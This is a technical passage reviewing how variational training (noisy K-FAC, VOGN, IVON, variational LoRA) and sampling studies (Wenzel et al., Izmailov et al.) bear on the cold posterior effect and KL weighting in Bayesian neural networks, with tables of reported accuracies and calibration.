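A natural gradient measures the size of a training step by how much it changes q, so the mean of a weight moves further when its variance is large. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference*, showed that for a Gaussian q, following the natural gradient closely resembles running a familiar optimiser with random noise added to the weights. The optimiser's running estimate of the loss's curvature also sets the variance of q, which is smaller where the curvature is higher. Their "noisy Adam" fits a mean-field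 q, while "noisy K-FAC" also represents correlations between the weights of each layer.

They tested both on CIFAR-10 with a version of the image classifier VGG16 that has half the usual number of filters. In some runs they used data augmentation, which trains on randomly cropped and mirrored images. They multiplied the KL term by 0.1 with augmentation (equivalent to κ = 10) and by 0.5 without it (κ = 2). They justified the smaller weight by saying that augmentation in effect increases N, but this doesn't explain why they also needed κ = 2 without augmentation. They set the prior variance to 0.1 for networks without batch normalisation.

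Without augmentation or batch normalisation, noisy K-FAC reached 85.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.8 for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 82.7 for noisy Adam. With both, noisy K-FAC reached 92.0 per cent and SGD 91.4. The mean-field methods were extremely unstable with batch normalisation and worked only with a very small KL weight. The layer sizes that Zhang and colleagues list imply that the network has at least 2.5 million weights, so D/N is at least 50. A κ of 2 or 10, well below D/N, was enough for good accuracy, at least when q includes correlations.

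### Variational training on ImageNet

Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, scaled a mean-field method called VOGN to ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They corrected for data augmentation by multiplying N in the objective by a factor. For CIFAR-10 they used a factor of 10, counting five distinct crops of each image (four corners and the centre) in two orientations. For ImageNet, where the crops keep more of each image, they used 5.

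In some runs they started with a reduced KL weight and raised it to 1, as Hinton and van Camp had done. The table combines both adjustments into κ and compares VOGN with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Accuracies are in per cent, with training images first and validation images second.

| Network and data | κ, start to end | Prior variance | VOGN | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
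| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 10 to 1 | 0.01 | 70.8 / 67.3 | 72.0 / 67.7 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 20 to 1 | 2 | 79.1 / 69.0 | 100.0 / 67.9 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, augmentation | 20 to 10 | 2 | 81.2 / 75.5 | 97.9 / 73.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, augmentation | 10 | 0.02 | 91.6 / 84.3 | 97.7 / 86.0 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, augmentation | 5 | 0.0075 | 73.9 / 67.4 | 81.0 / 66.4 |

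The weight decay listed for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is ten times what the other listed settings imply. It matches an augmentation factor of 1, so κ may have been 1 in that run.

VOGN fitted the training images less closely than Adam in all five rows, but its validation accuracy was higher in three. On ImageNet its ECE was 2.9 per cent, compared with 6.4 for Adam and 6.7 for SGD. The method of Blundell and colleagues reached only 64.6 per cent accuracy on LeNet-5 after 800 passes through the data, and Osawa and colleagues could not train the larger networks with it.

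Raising the prior variance from 0.00075 to 0.0075 on ImageNet also improved validation accuracy and widened the gap between training and validation accuracy from 2.3 to 6.4 points. Osawa and colleagues found that the augmentation factor only needed to be the right order of magnitude, as long as they then tuned the prior variance.

Two of the runs in the table clearly ended at κ = 1, but they are not clean tests of the ordinary ELBO. When VOGN computes the variance of q, it adds a constant called damping to the curvature, which limits the variance even of weights that have no effect on the loss. The listed settings give a limit of about 1 per cent of the prior variance for AlexNet without augmentation, so q could not have returned to the prior even if the ELBO was highest there. The limit was about 67 per cent for LeNet-5 and, at κ = 5, about 17 per cent for ImageNet.

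### How IVON updates the weights

In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) removed the damping and reduced the computation to roughly that of Adam. Their optimiser, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), fits a mean-field q by storing a mean m and a curvature estimate h for each weight. It also uses a weight decay δ and an effective sample size, which replaces N in the objective and therefore equals κN.

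Training starts with ordinary initial weights as the means and the same value h₀ as every weight's curvature. Each step then does the following:

1. Draw each weight w from a Gaussian with mean m and variance σ² = 1/(κN(h + δ)).
2. Compute the gradient ĝ of the average loss on a batch of examples, using the drawn weights.
3. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝ(w − m)/σ².
4. Average the gradient over recent steps to get ḡ.
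5. Replace h by β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ), where β₂ is slightly below 1.
6. Move the mean by −α(ḡ + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate.

The estimate in step 3 works because, for a Gaussian q, it averages to the second derivative of the loss. For example, if the loss is aw²/2, the gradient is aw, and the average of aw(w − m)/σ² is a. A single estimate can be negative, which could make the variance in step 1 negative. The last term in step 5 keeps the variance positive. With u = (1 − β₂)(h − ĥ)/(h + δ), the step multiplies h + δ by ½[1 + (1 − u)²], which is never less than one half.

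### The effective sample size

The multiplier κ appears only in step 1, in the variance. It affects the means indirectly, because a larger κ reduces the noise in the weights at which IVON computes the gradient.

Shen and colleagues specify the prior through the weight decay, which corresponds to a prior variance of 1/(κNδ). Raising κ while keeping δ fixed therefore narrows the prior by the same factor. With ℓ(w) as the average loss per example, the target distribution is proportional to

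exp(−κNℓ(w) − κNδ|w|²/2) = [exp(−Nℓ(w)) exp(−Nδ|w|²/2)]^κ.

This is a cold posterior with temperature 1/κ, for a prior variance of 1/(Nδ). Zhang et al. and Osawa et al. instead set the prior variance separately, so changing κ alone in their methods gives a tempered posterior.

Shen and colleagues set the effective sample size to N, the number of original images, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the main ImageNet comparison, so κ was 1. They did not increase N to account for augmentation. The weight decay gives a prior variance of 0.1 on the two CIFAR datasets and about 0.016 on ImageNet.

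They also fine-tuned language models on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, some with few examples. For very small datasets they recommend an effective sample size above N, because they found it can improve performance and stabilise short training runs. The smallest task has about 2,500 examples and their largest model has 440 million weights, so D/N is about 176,000. They don't give exact values of κ for these runs, but they clearly departed from the ordinary ELBO on the smallest datasets.

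### Accuracy and calibration at κ = 1

The table gives test accuracy, then ECE, both in per cent. AdamW is Adam with separate weight decay. The IVON results average the predictions of 64 draws from q.

| Network and data | D/N | AdamW | SGD | IVON, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 90.0 / 7.4 | 91.9 / 4.0 | 92.7 / 0.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20 | 75.2 / 6.6 | 76.6 / 3.8 | 77.5 / 2.2 |
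| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 110 | 47.3 / 42.1 | 61.4 / 13.8 | 62.7 / 1.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 220 | 64.1 / 27.8 | 74.5 / 11.3 | 75.1 / 2.1 |

SGD is the stronger baseline, since AdamW overfitted badly on the smaller datasets. IVON was about one percentage point more accurate than SGD and much better calibrated, even when the network had 220 weights per label. An exception was the small ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet, where IVON was about as accurate as SGD but worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 6.0 per cent against SGD's 2.0 per cent.

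Shen and colleagues also trained the language model GPT-2 from scratch in three sizes. IVON reached a lower validation perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) than AdamW at every size, with 17.9 against 18.1 for 125 million weights, 14.1 against 14.5 for 355 million, and 12.6 against 13.0 for 773 million. IVON's training loss was no higher than AdamW's, so it did not underfit. But the models processed about 49 billion tokens during training, many more than the number of weights, so this is a weak test of the overparameterised case. The listed settings for GPT-2 also don't include an effective sample size.

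### Why the initial variance matters

Shen and colleagues varied the initial curvature h₀ for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. A larger h₀ makes q narrower at the start but doesn't change the objective. The initial standard deviations below follow from κ = 1 and the weight decay of 0.0002. The prior's standard deviation is 0.32.

| h₀ | Initial σ | Accuracy (per cent) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 9.9 | 2.303 |
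| 0.005 | 0.062 | 82.8 | 0.561 |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 91.7 | 0.278 |
| 0.5 | 0.0063 | 92.7 | 0.217 |
| 5 | 0.0020 | 92.3 | 0.261 |

With the widest initial q, the network's predictions were uniform over the ten classes. Its accuracy was highest with h₀ = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments. Training with the same ELBO can therefore produce a useless network or a good one, depending on how q is initialised.

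Which of the two has the higher ELBO? The published settings allow a rough estimate. Training took 200,000 steps with β₂ = 1 − 10⁻⁵, so at the end h still contained e⁻², or 13.5 per cent, of its initial value. For h₀ = 0.5 this is about 0.068. Unless the curvature estimates for a weight were negative on average, its final variance was at most

δ/(h + δ) = 0.0002/0.068,

or about 0.3 per cent of the prior variance. By the formula for a single weight, this adds at least 2.4 nats to the KL term, or about 657,000 nats for all 272,000 weights. The most that a classifier can gain over uniform guessing on 50,000 labels is only 115,000 nats.

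A network that guesses can have a much smaller KL term. As in the first section's ResNet-50 example, concentrating the final layer's 650 parameters near zero and leaving the rest at the prior gives a KL term below 3,000 nats. This network's ELBO is more than 500,000 nats higher than the accurate network's. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the same estimate gives the trained network a KL term of at least 26 million nats, while fitting the labels can raise the expected log-likelihood by at most 230,000 nats over uniform guessing.

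IVON starts training with a narrow q, and the variances adapt so slowly that they are still far below the prior's when training ends. Its success at κ = 1 therefore doesn't show that the ordinary ELBO is highest for a good network. Hinton and van Camp's useful network also had a worse objective value than the trivial solution.

Starting from a narrow q may matter more than the choice of optimiser. Shen and colleagues also ran Blundell and colleagues' method on ResNet-20 from the same initial q, without a cold posterior. It reached 91.1 per cent accuracy, only 1.6 points below IVON, although its ECE was 5.3 per cent.

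### Random weights only in low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an efficient way to fine-tune a language model. It freezes each chosen weight matrix, adds the product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only A and B. For a 3,000 × 3,000 matrix and a rank of 8, A and B together have 48,000 entries, while the full matrix has nine million. If only these 48,000 entries are random, the KL term covers nearly 200 times fewer weights. However, with a few thousand labels, even one such pair of matrices is overparameterised.

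In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained the entries of both LoRA matrices with IVON. The prior has mean zero, and setting the entries to zero restores the pretrained network, so pulling the means towards the prior limits the change from that network, much as L2-SP does in full fine-tuning.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, on six sets of commonsense questions. The table gives averages over the six, with accuracy and ECE in per cent. BLoB is an earlier variational method that makes only A random. The Laplace method starts from the weights trained with AdamW.

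| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| Laplace, with correlations | 79.2 | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 80.1 | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, 10 draws from q | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean weights | 80.8 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON, 10 draws from q | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |

IVON had the highest accuracy and BLoB the best calibration. Averaging over draws from q reduced BLoB's accuracy by 1.7 points but hardly changed IVON's. Part of IVON's advantage may come from an extra step after training that zeroes the 10 per cent of entries with the largest variance in each matrix. The earlier *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) reported that IVON improved accuracy by 2.8 points and ECE by 4.6 points over AdamW for a Llama-2 model with seven billion weights.

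Cong and colleagues treat the effective sample size as adjustable, and note that setting it above N gives a colder posterior and can stabilise training. The adapters reduce the KL term whatever the value of κ, but a larger κ could also have contributed to the good fit, so these results don't establish that κ = 1 is enough when few weights are random.

### Training without a KL term

Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, remove the KL term and maximise only the expected log-likelihood. This objective is the limit of the reweighted ELBO, divided by κ, as κ goes to infinity. One way to maximise it is to shrink q to a single weight vector that fits the data. Wenger and colleagues show that gradient descent need not shrink q this way if q starts at the prior.

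Their main theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than labels. The variational distribution has mean μ and covariance SSᵀ, where S is a dense matrix, and training adjusts both μ and S. For one example with input x and label y, the expected squared error is

(y − x·μ)² + |Sᵀx|².

The gradient with respect to μ is a multiple of x, and so is every column of the gradient with respect to S. Training therefore leaves q equal to the prior except along directions spanned by the training inputs, where the variance falls to zero and the mean fits every label exactly.

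Among all the distributions in the family that fit the labels perfectly, this q is the closest to the prior in 2-Wasserstein distance. The squared distance is the smallest average squared movement needed to turn draws from one distribution into draws from the other. With a standard Gaussian prior, removing all the variance along one direction adds only 1 to the squared distance, but makes the KL divergence infinite. Removing it along N independent directions adds N to the squared distance, however many weights there are.

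q needs a dense matrix S to have zero variance at the training inputs and stay uncertain elsewhere. A mean-field q has zero variance at a training input only if every weight with a non-zero input has zero variance. In a typical regression, requiring this at every training input would collapse q to a single weight vector. Even with a dense S, the model reproduces errors in the training labels exactly, while an ordinary posterior treats part of the labels' variation as noise.

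Wenger and colleagues prove a similar result for binary classification with linearly separable data. They expect deep networks to behave in more complex ways, and tested them on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They treated only the weights of the input and output layers as random variables, and started the other layers from pretrained values except on MNIST. In their ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100, the output layer has about 51,000 of the network's roughly 21 million weights.

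The method's test error was similar to that of most other Bayesian methods, though ensembles of separately trained networks were more accurate. The method was consistently among the best calibrated, and on corrupted images it had better NLL and ECE than the ensembles. Since nearly all the weights had single values rather than distributions, and most started from pretrained values, these experiments can't separate the effect of dropping the KL term from that of having few random weights.

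## The sampling experiments that named the cold posterior effect

The variational methods described so far fit a distribution q of a chosen shape to the posterior. A sampler instead produces a long sequence of weight vectors. If it runs accurately for long enough, it visits each region of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues used a sampler to test how well the posterior itself predicts. Averaging over the ordinary posterior gave worse predictions than a single conventionally trained network, while averaging over a posterior with a temperature far below 1 gave better ones. They named this the cold posterior effect.

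### Gradient descent with added noise

The sampler belongs to a family called stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo. It treats the weight vector w as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is the energy

U(w) = −ln p(y | w) − ln p(w).

Low points on the surface are weight vectors with high posterior probability. The particle has a velocity v, slows down through friction and receives random kicks. Leaving out one refinement described below, each step is

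v ← (1 − sγ) v − s ∇U(w) + √(2γsT) r

w ← w + s v,

where s is the step size, γ is the friction and r is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian noise. With small steps and exact gradients, the particle ends up visiting weight vectors with probability proportional to exp(−U(w)/T). At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and below 1 it is a cold posterior. At T = 0 the kicks vanish and the update becomes SGD with momentum, so the sampler is ordinary training plus noise of a known size.

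In practice, the gradient comes from a small batch of examples and the steps have a finite length, and both cause errors. To reduce these errors, Wenzel and colleagues rescaled the motion separately for each layer, according to the size of its gradients. They also let the step size fall from large to zero in repeated cycles and saved one network at the end of each cycle, where the error is smallest.

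### Results for images and text

The first experiment used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with data augmentation. The sampler made 1,500 passes through the 50,000 images, and the predictions were averages over 27 saved networks. The second used a CNN-LSTM to classify 20,000 IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. This network combines a convolutional layer with one that reads a text in order while updating a memory. Every weight in both networks had a Gaussian prior with variance 1. Wenzel and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.0001 to 1.

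ResNet-20 reached 88.2 per cent accuracy and an NLL of 0.358 at T = 1, compared with 92.2 per cent accuracy when trained with SGD. Wenzel and colleagues plotted the results at lower temperatures without listing them, but reported that accuracy and NLL were both clearly better below T = 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001 the averaged networks did better than the SGD network, so cooling added about four points of accuracy or more.

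The text classifier reached 82.0 per cent accuracy and an NLL of 0.425 at T = 1, again worse than SGD. Its best results came at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. SGD overfitted after about ten passes, but Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test result from any pass, which gave the baseline an advantage. Cooling also improved the ECE of both networks.

The sampler averages the predictions of 27 networks, while SGD uses a single network, so part of the gain over SGD may come from averaging. Averaging cannot explain the difference between temperatures, since the predictions at T = 1 are averages too.

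### Seven possible causes

If the prior and the likelihood are right and the sampler is accurate, T = 1 gives the best predictions on average. The cold posterior effect therefore suggests that at least one of these assumptions is false. Wenzel and colleagues tested seven explanations.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate simulation | Two temperature readings taken from the sampler | Both close to the target |
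| No correction for step errors | Comparison with an unbiased sampler on synthetic data | Close agreement, with T = 1 best for both |
| Noise from small batches | ResNet-20 with batches of 32 to 256 images | Best T below 1 for every batch size |
| Too few saved networks | Extrapolation to infinitely many | T = 1 still worse |
| Altered likelihood | ResNet-20 without augmentation or batch normalisation | Smaller gain in accuracy, none in NLL |
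| Unsuitable prior | Draws from the prior, and other prior variances | Poor prior, but no variance removed the effect |
| Loss of SGD's favourable starting point | SGD, then sampling, then SGD again | SGD regained its usual accuracy |

The first temperature reading uses the velocities, and in an accurate simulation 99 per cent of these readings fall inside an interval that the theory specifies. With both remedies at T = 1, the share was 98.9 per cent for ResNet-20 and 95.4 per cent for the text classifier. The second reading is the average of w·∇U(w)/D, which should equal T. It was 0.94 for ResNet-20 and 0.99 for the text classifier. If the sampler ran too hot, cooling could appear to help only because it corrected the excess heat, but these readings show no sign of that.

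The remedies mattered far more for text than for images. Without either of them, the text classifier's accuracy at T = 1 was 50 per cent, the same as guessing, while ResNet-20 still reached 86.9 per cent.

To extrapolate, Wenzel and colleagues fitted the NLL as a constant plus terms that shrink as the number of saved networks grows. For ResNet-20 at T = 1, they estimated an NLL of 0.341 with infinitely many networks, which is better than the 0.358 they measured but worse than the results at low temperatures.

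### Whether the sampler had converged

The unbiased sampler in the table is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It simulates a similar motion with exact gradients, then accepts or rejects each move to remove the bias from finite steps. Running it on ResNet-20 would have taken too much computation, so Wenzel and colleagues used small networks with ten units per hidden layer and 100 synthetic examples in three classes. They drew the labels from a network whose weights came from the prior, which guarantees that T = 1 is best on average. Any cold posterior effect would therefore have come from the sampler, and neither sampler produced one.

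The check is weaker than it looks because none of the networks could predict the labels much better than chance. The plotted NLLs lie between about 1.07 and 1.11, and guessing uniformly among three classes gives 1.10. A poor sampler could therefore have scored nearly as well as a good one. In his notes on the paper, Matt Graham also questions whether agreement on such small models carries over to realistic ones.

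Soon after the paper appeared, Yuling Yao (2020) raised broader doubts in *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* Yao points out that the sampler omits the accept-or-reject step and that Wenzel and colleagues did not use the more obvious convergence test of starting several runs in different places and checking whether they mix. Yao also saw a gap between the two samplers on the synthetic data for networks with two or three layers, and doubted that even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would mix in a model like ResNet-20.

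The missing test matters because both temperature readings describe local motion, so a run that explored one region thoroughly and never found the others could pass both. For the synthetic data, Wenzel and colleagues compared five runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The runs agreed well at temperatures from 0.05 to 1, but mixed much less well below 0.05 in the networks with two or three layers. The two samplers' predictions differed little, with a KL divergence of around 0.001 nats for these networks. None of this shows whether the ResNet-20 run at T = 1 represented the whole posterior.

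An accurate sampler would not guarantee good predictions either. Yao simulated data from a linear regression with 100 examples and 20 coefficients, and found that a variational approximation predicted new data better than samples from the exact posterior. The approximation was too narrow, and Yao suggests that this acted like a stronger prior. T = 1 is optimal only on average over true weights drawn from the prior, so another temperature can predict better for a particular set of weights even when the form of the model is correct.

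### The likelihood and the prior

Data augmentation and batch normalisation both change the function that the sampler treats as the likelihood. Batch normalisation makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch. To test their influence, Wenzel and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 without augmentation and with normalisation applied to each image separately. Its best accuracy was 87.8 per cent, at T = 0.019, against 87.1 per cent at T = 1. The NLLs at these two temperatures did not differ meaningfully (0.393 and 0.392, respectively).

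They called the result "slightly inconclusive" and concluded that an altered likelihood probably does not explain the effect, because the text classifier used neither technique and still showed it. But most of the benefit of cooling on CIFAR-10 had disappeared, and later Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs showed no benefit on the text classifier's review dataset.

The evidence against the prior is stronger. As the first section described, a network drawn from it makes nearly the same prediction for every image. Setting each layer's prior variance by a standard rule for initial weights fixed neither this problem nor the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues also tried prior variances from 0.001 to 10 for ResNet-20. The best temperature was well below 1 for every variance, and with a variance of 0.001 the network did poorly at all temperatures. They concluded that the prior is probably involved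 but that rescaling it is not enough.

The first commenter on Yao's post objected that every prior in these tests was fixed in advance. Researchers in the 1990s had instead let Bayesian networks learn a separate prior scale for each group of weights. Wenzel and colleagues did not test such priors, so their results rule out a single well-chosen variance but not a learned prior.

### A cold posterior as a tempered one

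As the first section noted, raising a Gaussian prior with variance λ to the power 1/T changes its variance to λT, because

[exp(−w²/(2λ))]^(1/T) = exp(−w²/(2λT)).

A cold posterior with prior variance λ is therefore the same as the tempered posterior at the same temperature with prior variance λT. The same holds for a Gaussian prior centred on pretrained weights, because raising it to a power changes its variance but not its centre. The equivalence depends on the prior being Gaussian. Raising a heavy-tailed prior such as Student's t to a power above 1 makes its tails lighter, so adjusting its variance alone would not reproduce the effect.

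At T = 0.01, the experiments with prior variance 1 thus multiplied the log-likelihood by 100 and reduced the prior's standard deviation to 0.1. In the notes, Graham suggests that the narrower prior was the main reason the predictions improved, and regrets that Wenzel and colleagues did not give the prior and the likelihood separate temperatures. Graham observes that raising a two-class likelihood to the power 1/T hardly changes the shape of its curve and mostly shifts it sideways.

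The shift is large, however. At T = 0.01, the powered likelihood reaches one half only when the network favours the correct class by about 144 to 1 (log-odds of about 5), compared with even odds at T = 1. The sweep of prior variances also partly separates the effect of a narrower prior from that of a stronger likelihood. Cooling improved predictions even with prior variances of 0.1 and 0.01, where the prior is already narrower at T = 1, so narrowing the prior without strengthening the likelihood was not enough.

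### Are the objectives mathematically different?

Harvey and colleagues call the cold posterior objective "mathematically different" from their data-emphasised ELBO because it multiplies the whole log posterior, not just the log-likelihood. This is correct for a fixed prior variance, since the two objectives then target different distributions. If a researcher chooses the prior variance freely, for instance with a validation set, the objectives differ only in how the prior variance is labelled. All three priors in their fine-tuning experiments are Gaussian, so this equivalence applies to all of them.

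Learning the prior variance by gradient brings back a real difference. The variational objective for a cold posterior is

κ E_q[ln p(y | w) + ln p(w)] − E_q[ln q(w)], with κ = 1/T.

Suppose q equals the prior and both have variance λ. The last two contributions, from the prior and from q, then add up to

−(κ − 1)(D/2) ln λ + a constant,

which grows without limit as λ approaches zero. A classifier's fit term stays finite in the meantime, so the objective has no maximum and pushes every weight towards the prior's mean. In the ResNet-50 example with D = 23.5 million and κ = 23,500, each halving of λ adds about 190 billion nats. Fitting 1,000 labels perfectly instead of guessing adds only 54 million, even after multiplication by κ.

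The problem arises because a density raised to a power no longer integrates to one. Dividing the powered prior by its integral gives a Gaussian with variance λ/κ, and the objective becomes the data-emphasised ELBO for that variance. Harvey and colleagues are therefore right that their method learns hyperparameters during training, but this does not imply that the resulting distributions over weights lie outside the cold posterior family.

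Neither objective corresponds to ordinary Bayesian inference for a classifier. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, squaring them (T = 0.5) gives 0.81 and 0.01, which sum to 0.82 instead of 1. This sum depends on the weights, so dividing by it to normalise the probabilities changes the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues used this argument against an earlier claim that a cold posterior is simply the ordinary posterior for a modified likelihood. They found that an extra class could absorb the missing 0.18, but rejected this because the model would assign probability to an event known to be impossible.

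Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) point out in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that in Gaussian process regression, every positive temperature corresponds to a valid posterior under a modified prior. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/T multiplies the noise variance by T, and the result is still a proper Gaussian likelihood. Tuning T is then much like choosing hyperparameters by maximising the evidence. They find no such direct equivalence for classification, where they attribute the benefit of cooling to labels that are cleaner than the model assumes.

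### What does not carry over from the ELBO

Wenzel and colleagues treated variational training with a reduced KL term as further evidence of the same effect. They listed four papers that used KL weights from 1/2 down to 0.00001, alongside four sampling papers that used temperatures from 1/5 to below 0.001. Two of the sampling papers had lowered the temperature by accident, and a third had lowered it to allow for data augmentation.

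The two lists may have different causes. In an overparameterised model, the limited shape of q can by itself make κ = 1 underfit. A sampler does not have this restriction and can follow correlations between weights.

In the regression with 20 labels, the randomness of the weights under the exact posterior lowers the expected log-likelihood by at most half a nat per label, or 10 nats in total, however many weights there are. With the best isotropic q, the reduction was about 339 nats for 1,024 weights and nearly 1,000 for a million. Forcing one simple shape on D weights therefore cannot by itself explain an effect found with an accurate sampler.

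The failures also differ in size. At T = 1, ResNet-20 was about four percentage points less accurate with the sampler than with SGD, whereas a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with the ordinary ELBO made nearly uniform predictions.

If each extra weight imposed a similar penalty on the sampler, T = 1 should do worst when labels are scarce. Wenzel and colleagues reduced the training sets and compared the posterior at T = 1 with SGD on the same energy U(w). ResNet-20 showed the reverse, as the posterior's predictions worsened only gradually while SGD's NLL rose sharply. The text classifier followed the expected pattern, with its posterior predictions deteriorating faster than SGD's.

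Like the ELBO, the exact posterior balances the likelihood against the prior, and with few labels it stays close to the prior in most directions. If typical draws from the prior are poor classifiers, upweighting the likelihood can improve a sampler's predictions too. The problem then lies in the model, so a more flexible q would not fix it.

### Best temperatures compared with N/D

The data-emphasised ELBO sets κ = D/N, equivalent to a temperature of T = N/D. The comparison below concerns only the strength of the likelihood, because Harvey and colleagues learn the prior variance, while the main sampling experiments fixed it at 1. The ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights. The text classifier has about 2.6 million if it stores 128 numbers for each of its 20,000 words, as in the public code example that Wenzel and colleagues started from.

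| Experiment | N | D | N/D | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 270,000 | 0.18 | below 0.1 |
| ResNet-20, no augmentation or batch normalisation | 50,000 | 270,000 | 0.18 | 0.019 for accuracy, no clear gain in NLL |
| CNN-LSTM, IMDB | 20,000 | 2.6 million | 0.008 | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| Synthetic data, three hidden layers | 100 | 313 | 0.32 | 1 |

N/D does not predict these temperatures well. ResNet-20 has about five weights per label but did best with a multiplier above 10, and at a multiplier of 10,000 it still outperformed SGD. The text classifier has about 130 weights per label, and its best multipliers lay between 5 and 100. The synthetic network has three weights per label and needed no multiplier, because its prior and likelihood were correct.

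One experiment does suggest that D/N matters. Wenzel and colleagues trained fully connected networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and found that larger networks performed best at lower temperatures. However, every weight had a prior variance of 1 at every width. A unit in a wider network sums more random terms, so its input varies more under the prior. Widening the network therefore changed the prior over functions as well as D. Cooling narrows the prior on each weight and partly reverses this change. The trend could arise because the prior becomes less suitable as the network grows, even if there is no separate penalty for each additional weight.

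## Exact sampling, data augmentation and the prior

It was unclear whether Wenzel and colleagues' sampler had explored the whole posterior, and data augmentation had altered the likelihood in their main image experiments. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) addressed both problems in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They sampled the same kinds of network far more accurately and concluded that the cold posterior effect is largely an artefact of data augmentation.

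### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on full-size networks

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the unbiased sampler that Wenzel and colleagues had run only on small networks. It computes each gradient from the whole training set and corrects for the finite step size, so a long enough run draws from the exact posterior.

Izmailov and colleagues used a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a CNN-LSTM for the IMDB film reviews. They left out data augmentation and, in the ResNet, replaced batch normalisation with a method that treats each image separately. On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 gradient steps, and each step used all 40,960 images. They ran three chains of 290 samples each on 512 of Google's machine learning chips, which added up to more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for ordinary training.

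They also ran the convergence check that Yao had missed in the earlier work, comparing the variation within each run to the variation across runs. By the usual criterion, the runs agreed on about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent for IMDB. The sampler therefore mixed well in its predictions, but it did not mix fully in its weights, some of which still differed greatly between runs.

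At T = 1, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 89.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 88.5 per cent for an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks and 83.4 per cent for a single network trained with SGD. The ordinary posterior did better than SGD, whereas Wenzel and colleagues had found that it did worse. However, none of the networks in this comparison used data augmentation, and the SGD network of Wenzel and colleagues had reached 92.2 per cent with it.

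### Temperature with and without augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the IMDB reviews at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. Accuracy and NLL were best at T = 1, while ECE was slightly better at lower temperatures. The network has about 130 weights per label, so having many more weights than labels is not enough to produce a cold posterior effect when the sampler is accurate.

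For CIFAR-10, they used Wenzel and colleagues' sampler, which needs less computation, and ran it with and without augmentation and batch normalisation. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, followed by NLL.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5 / 0.376 | 91.1 / 0.282 |
| Each image separately | yes | 85.5 / 0.434 | 89.6 / 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9 / 0.401 | 85.2 / 0.479 |
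| Each image separately | no | 84.3 / 0.471 | 80.8 / 0.574 |

Cooling helped only when the data were augmented, whichever normalisation the network used. The sampler was the same in all four rows, so its errors alone cannot explain the difference.

Cooling slightly improved accuracy in Wenzel and colleagues' own earlier run without augmentation or batch normalisation, but clearly reduced it in the run in the last row of the table. Their network was also more accurate at T = 1 (87.1 per cent against 84.3), so differences in the sampling runs may explain the disagreement.

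### The disagreement about film reviews

The text classifier is harder to explain, because Wenzel and colleagues found a cold posterior effect there without using augmentation. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) cites this result as evidence that the effect can arise without augmentation. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) disputes this, citing later work that found no effect on IMDB.

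One of two design differences that could explain the conflict is the accuracy of the sampling. When Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' published code with its default settings, the text classifier reached 85.5 per cent accuracy and an NLL of 0.35 at T = 1, compared with the 81 per cent and 0.45 they read from a plot in the original paper. Wenzel and colleagues had also obtained better results at T = 1 with larger batches, which give less noisy gradients.

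The other difference is the prior variance, which Wenzel and colleagues fixed at 1. Izmailov and colleagues chose theirs, 1/40 for IMDB, by validation at T = 1, which favours T = 1 in a later temperature sweep. The sweep used 1/40 according to their main text but 1/50 according to their appendix. Cooling also narrows a Gaussian prior, so at its best temperatures (about 0.01 to 0.2) the original text classifier had a prior about as narrow as the new experiment's at T = 1.

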